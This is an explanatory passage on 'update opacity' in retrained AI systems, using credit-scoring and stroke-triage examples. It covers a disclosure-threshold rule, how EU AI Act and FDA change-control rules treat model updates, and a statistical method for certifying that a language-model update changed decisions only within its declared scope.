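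Separate explanations of the two scores might not show why the score changed. Suppose her income contributed −0.05 to the score in the March explanation and +0.01 in the June explanation. Both explanations could be accurate, but they would not show whether the lender had corrected an error, responded to new repayment data or changed how it treated everyone with a similar income.

Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe the problem as a failure to get usable information to the people who need it. Sometimes the information does not exist because nobody kept the old version or logged the change. It may also be available only in technical documents that users cannot find or have no time to read, or users may have the right document but be unable to understand it. Better interpretability tools would help more with the first difficulty than with the others.

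Their standard for a solution requires users to understand only enough to recognise the basis of the difference, communicate it and act on it, rather than have a full causal account of the update. This makes the problem much more manageable, since developers often know why they retrained a model and can measure whose results changed. But a disclosure could meet this standard even if nobody knew what had changed inside the network.

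Ferrario and Hatherley use a hypothetical system for emergency stroke care to illustrate the problem. It reads brain scans and patient details, then recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist centre, or waiting and reassessing. After eight months, the hospitals upgrade the software on their scanners, which alters the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on newer cases and adjusts its decision threshold.

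Overall accuracy improves a little, and the system stays within its approved limits. However, it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate symptoms, and its recommendations for borderline cases change more often. Experienced staff notice the difference but do not know the reason. Four days after the update, a doctor who has not heard about it keeps a patient under observation who should have gone to the specialist centre, and the patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the system was within its limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

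### Which changes to disclose, and to whom

Reporting every update would bury doctors in notices, and reporting none would leave them with outdated expectations. Ferrario and Hatherley propose a threshold. Before release, the provider chooses a set of measurements that describe whether the system is working properly, such as its accuracy, its stability and its results for particular groups. Let m(t₀) be the list of results at release and m(tᵢ) the results after update i. If the update takes the system outside its approved limits, the provider has to reassess it, withdraw it or take other action. If the system stays within them, the provider discloses the update whenever

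Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here Δ measures the distance between the two lists, and ε is a threshold that depends on the setting. One simple choice for Δ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose overall accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.91, while the share of elderly patients recommended for transfer rises from 0.30 to 0.42. The distance is 0.01 + 0.12 = 0.13. With a threshold of 0.05, the provider would have to disclose the update.

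The content of the disclosure depends on the reader:

- Doctors see a brief notice on the triage screen that recommendations for patients over 75 may have changed, with a comparison one click away.
- Managers who oversee the system receive a structured summary.
- Auditors receive the full record, including the reason for the update and the test results.

The hospital also acknowledges the notice, so investigators can later find out who knew about the change. If the provider decides an update falls below the threshold, it must document that decision and take responsibility for it.

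The rule depends on choosing the right measurements. If the provider in the example had tracked only overall accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and the doctors would not have been notified. Someone therefore has to think in advance of measuring elderly patients separately, just as someone has to think of which attributes to change in a counterfactual test.

Comparing each version with the original would catch a slow drift but miss an update that reverses it. If the next update brought the transfer rate back to 0.30, the distance from the original would be close to zero and the rule would not require a notice, even if doctors had spent months getting used to 0.42. Also comparing each version with the last one that users knew about would catch this change. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tested the rule in a hospital, and they leave open how to choose the threshold and whether the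 notices would improve anyone's decisions.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Before selling such a system, the provider must show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, data, record-keeping and human oversight. The provider must also make the system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it properly. After the sale, the provider must keep monitoring the system's performance.

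Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems for a decision that significantly affects them. They can ask for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. The right covers one decision at a time, like the notices that American creditors must send after a rejection. The applicant could ask why the lender rejected her in March, but the right would not entitle her to learn why the same application succeeded in June.

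The Act deals with updates mainly through the concept of substantial modification. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change after release is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For a system that continues to learn, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

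For example, the lender could describe quarterly retraining in its original assessment and state how much accuracy might change. If the June retraining stayed within that description, the lender would not need a new assessment, although it would still have to monitor the system and keep the documentation up to date. If the lender began using the model to set salaries, it would need a new assessment because the purpose would have changed.

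The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) takes a similar approach to medical devices. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer specifies which software changes it expects to make, and how it will make and check them while keeping the device safe and effective. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one. The framework also includes monitoring the device in use.

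Neither the EU nor the FDA requires providers to explain each update in a way that would remove update opacity. The EU's right to explanation covers decisions, and its rules on modification determine when a provider must repeat an assessment. The FDA's plans focus on whether a manufacturer made changes safely and as planned. A provider could comply with either set of rules without knowing why a particular patient's recommendation had changed. The stroke system illustrates this gap, since its update was permissible but still misled the people who relied on it.

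These rules do create a need for another kind of evidence. If regulators accept a change because the developer declared it in advance, somebody has to check that the update made the declared change and nothing else.

### Certifying that an update stayed within its limits

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, offer a way to do this for language models, and say they know of no earlier method that produces such evidence. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect, such as medical questions. The developer also publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. After training, the developer runs the old and new versions on the same inputs. Any changed decision outside the declared scope counts as leakage:

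λ = P(decision changes | input is outside the declared scope)

The method compares only the two versions' decisions, so it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The developer must set the scope in advance, because otherwise they could wait to see which decisions had changed and then declare exactly those.

A limit on the total number of changed decisions would not do the same job. Let m be the share of inputs inside the scope and λ_in the share of decisions that change there. The share of all decisions that change is then

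φ = mλ_in + (1 − m)λ

In one test, 8.9% of inputs were inside the update's intended scope, and 23.7% of decisions on those inputs changed. These changes alone made up 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would fail any limit on total change below 2.1%, even if it changed nothing outside its scope.

Accuracy scores can miss leakage too. One update meant to affect medical questions changed 9.9% of the decisions on other subjects, but accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 percentage points. About 4.4% of the decisions went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and the remaining 2.2% from one wrong answer to another.

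To certify an update, the developer keeps sampling inputs from outside the scope until the evidence shows that leakage is below a chosen limit. Ordinary statistical tests become unreliable if people check the results repeatedly and stop when they like what they see. Usama and Qadir use a test that stays valid however often people check. After t inputs with S changed decisions, it calculates for each possible leakage rate p

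M(p) = B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / [pˢ(1 − p)ᵗ⁻ˢ]

where B is the beta function, a standard mathematical function. The test rules out a rate p once M(p) reaches 20, if the developer accepts a 5% risk of a wrong certificate. When S is zero, the formula simplifies to

M(p) = 1 / [(t + 1)(1 − p)ᵗ]

The developer would then need 158 inputs to certify that leakage is no more than 5%. A developer who fixed the sample size beforehand and checked only once would need 59, so being able to check at any time adds about a hundred inputs. If 2% of the sampled decisions had changed, certification would take about 600 inputs.

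Most ordinary updates would fail to stay within their declared scope. Usama and Qadir tested models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, mainly on 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. They trained small sets of extra weights to change answers on one subject or to follow a new policy. Only about 7 to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared scope, so even an honest description of an update's purpose is a poor guide to which decisions it will change.

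Across 256 trained versions, leakage closely tracked how far the new model's output probabilities had moved from the old model's on inputs outside the scope (a rank correlation of 0.94). Common remedies, such as training more gently or mixing in older data, left leakage too high or removed much of the intended change when the update taught a general rule. A more targeted remedy that worked was to train the new version to reproduce the old version's decisions on unlabelled questions in the format the model would receive in use. Several types of update could then get a 5% certificate with a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. The main drawback was that one of the two main models lost part of a small improvement on medical questions.

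The method works only when a model's output amounts to a decision, such as a loan approval or a triage recommendation. In open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11 to 21% of responses, even though the model had not changed. Under those conditions, the method could not certify any update.

Even then, a certificate does not show that an update is fair. Suppose the lender declares that its June update will affect only self-employed applicants, and certifies that no more than 5% of decisions for other applicants changed. Up to 500 of 10,000 such decisions could have changed, all from the same few postcodes. The lender could reduce this risk by testing each postcode or racial group separately, but that would take more data. Like model diffing, the certificate would also not reveal a bias that the March model already had. Training the new version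 to copy the old one's decisions would tend to preserve that bias.

Certificates for successive updates can be combined by adding their limits, because a decision outside all the declared scopes can differ between the first and last versions only if at least one update changed it. After four updates with a limit of 5% each, at most 20% of decisions could have changed outside the scopes. After 90 nightly updates at the same limit, the total would exceed 100% and provide no guarantee. The lender would have to set a much stricter limit for each night or compare the latest version directly with the first. It would also have to declare a scope every evening before the model learned from the day's repayments, which is difficult when nobody knows what the model will learn.
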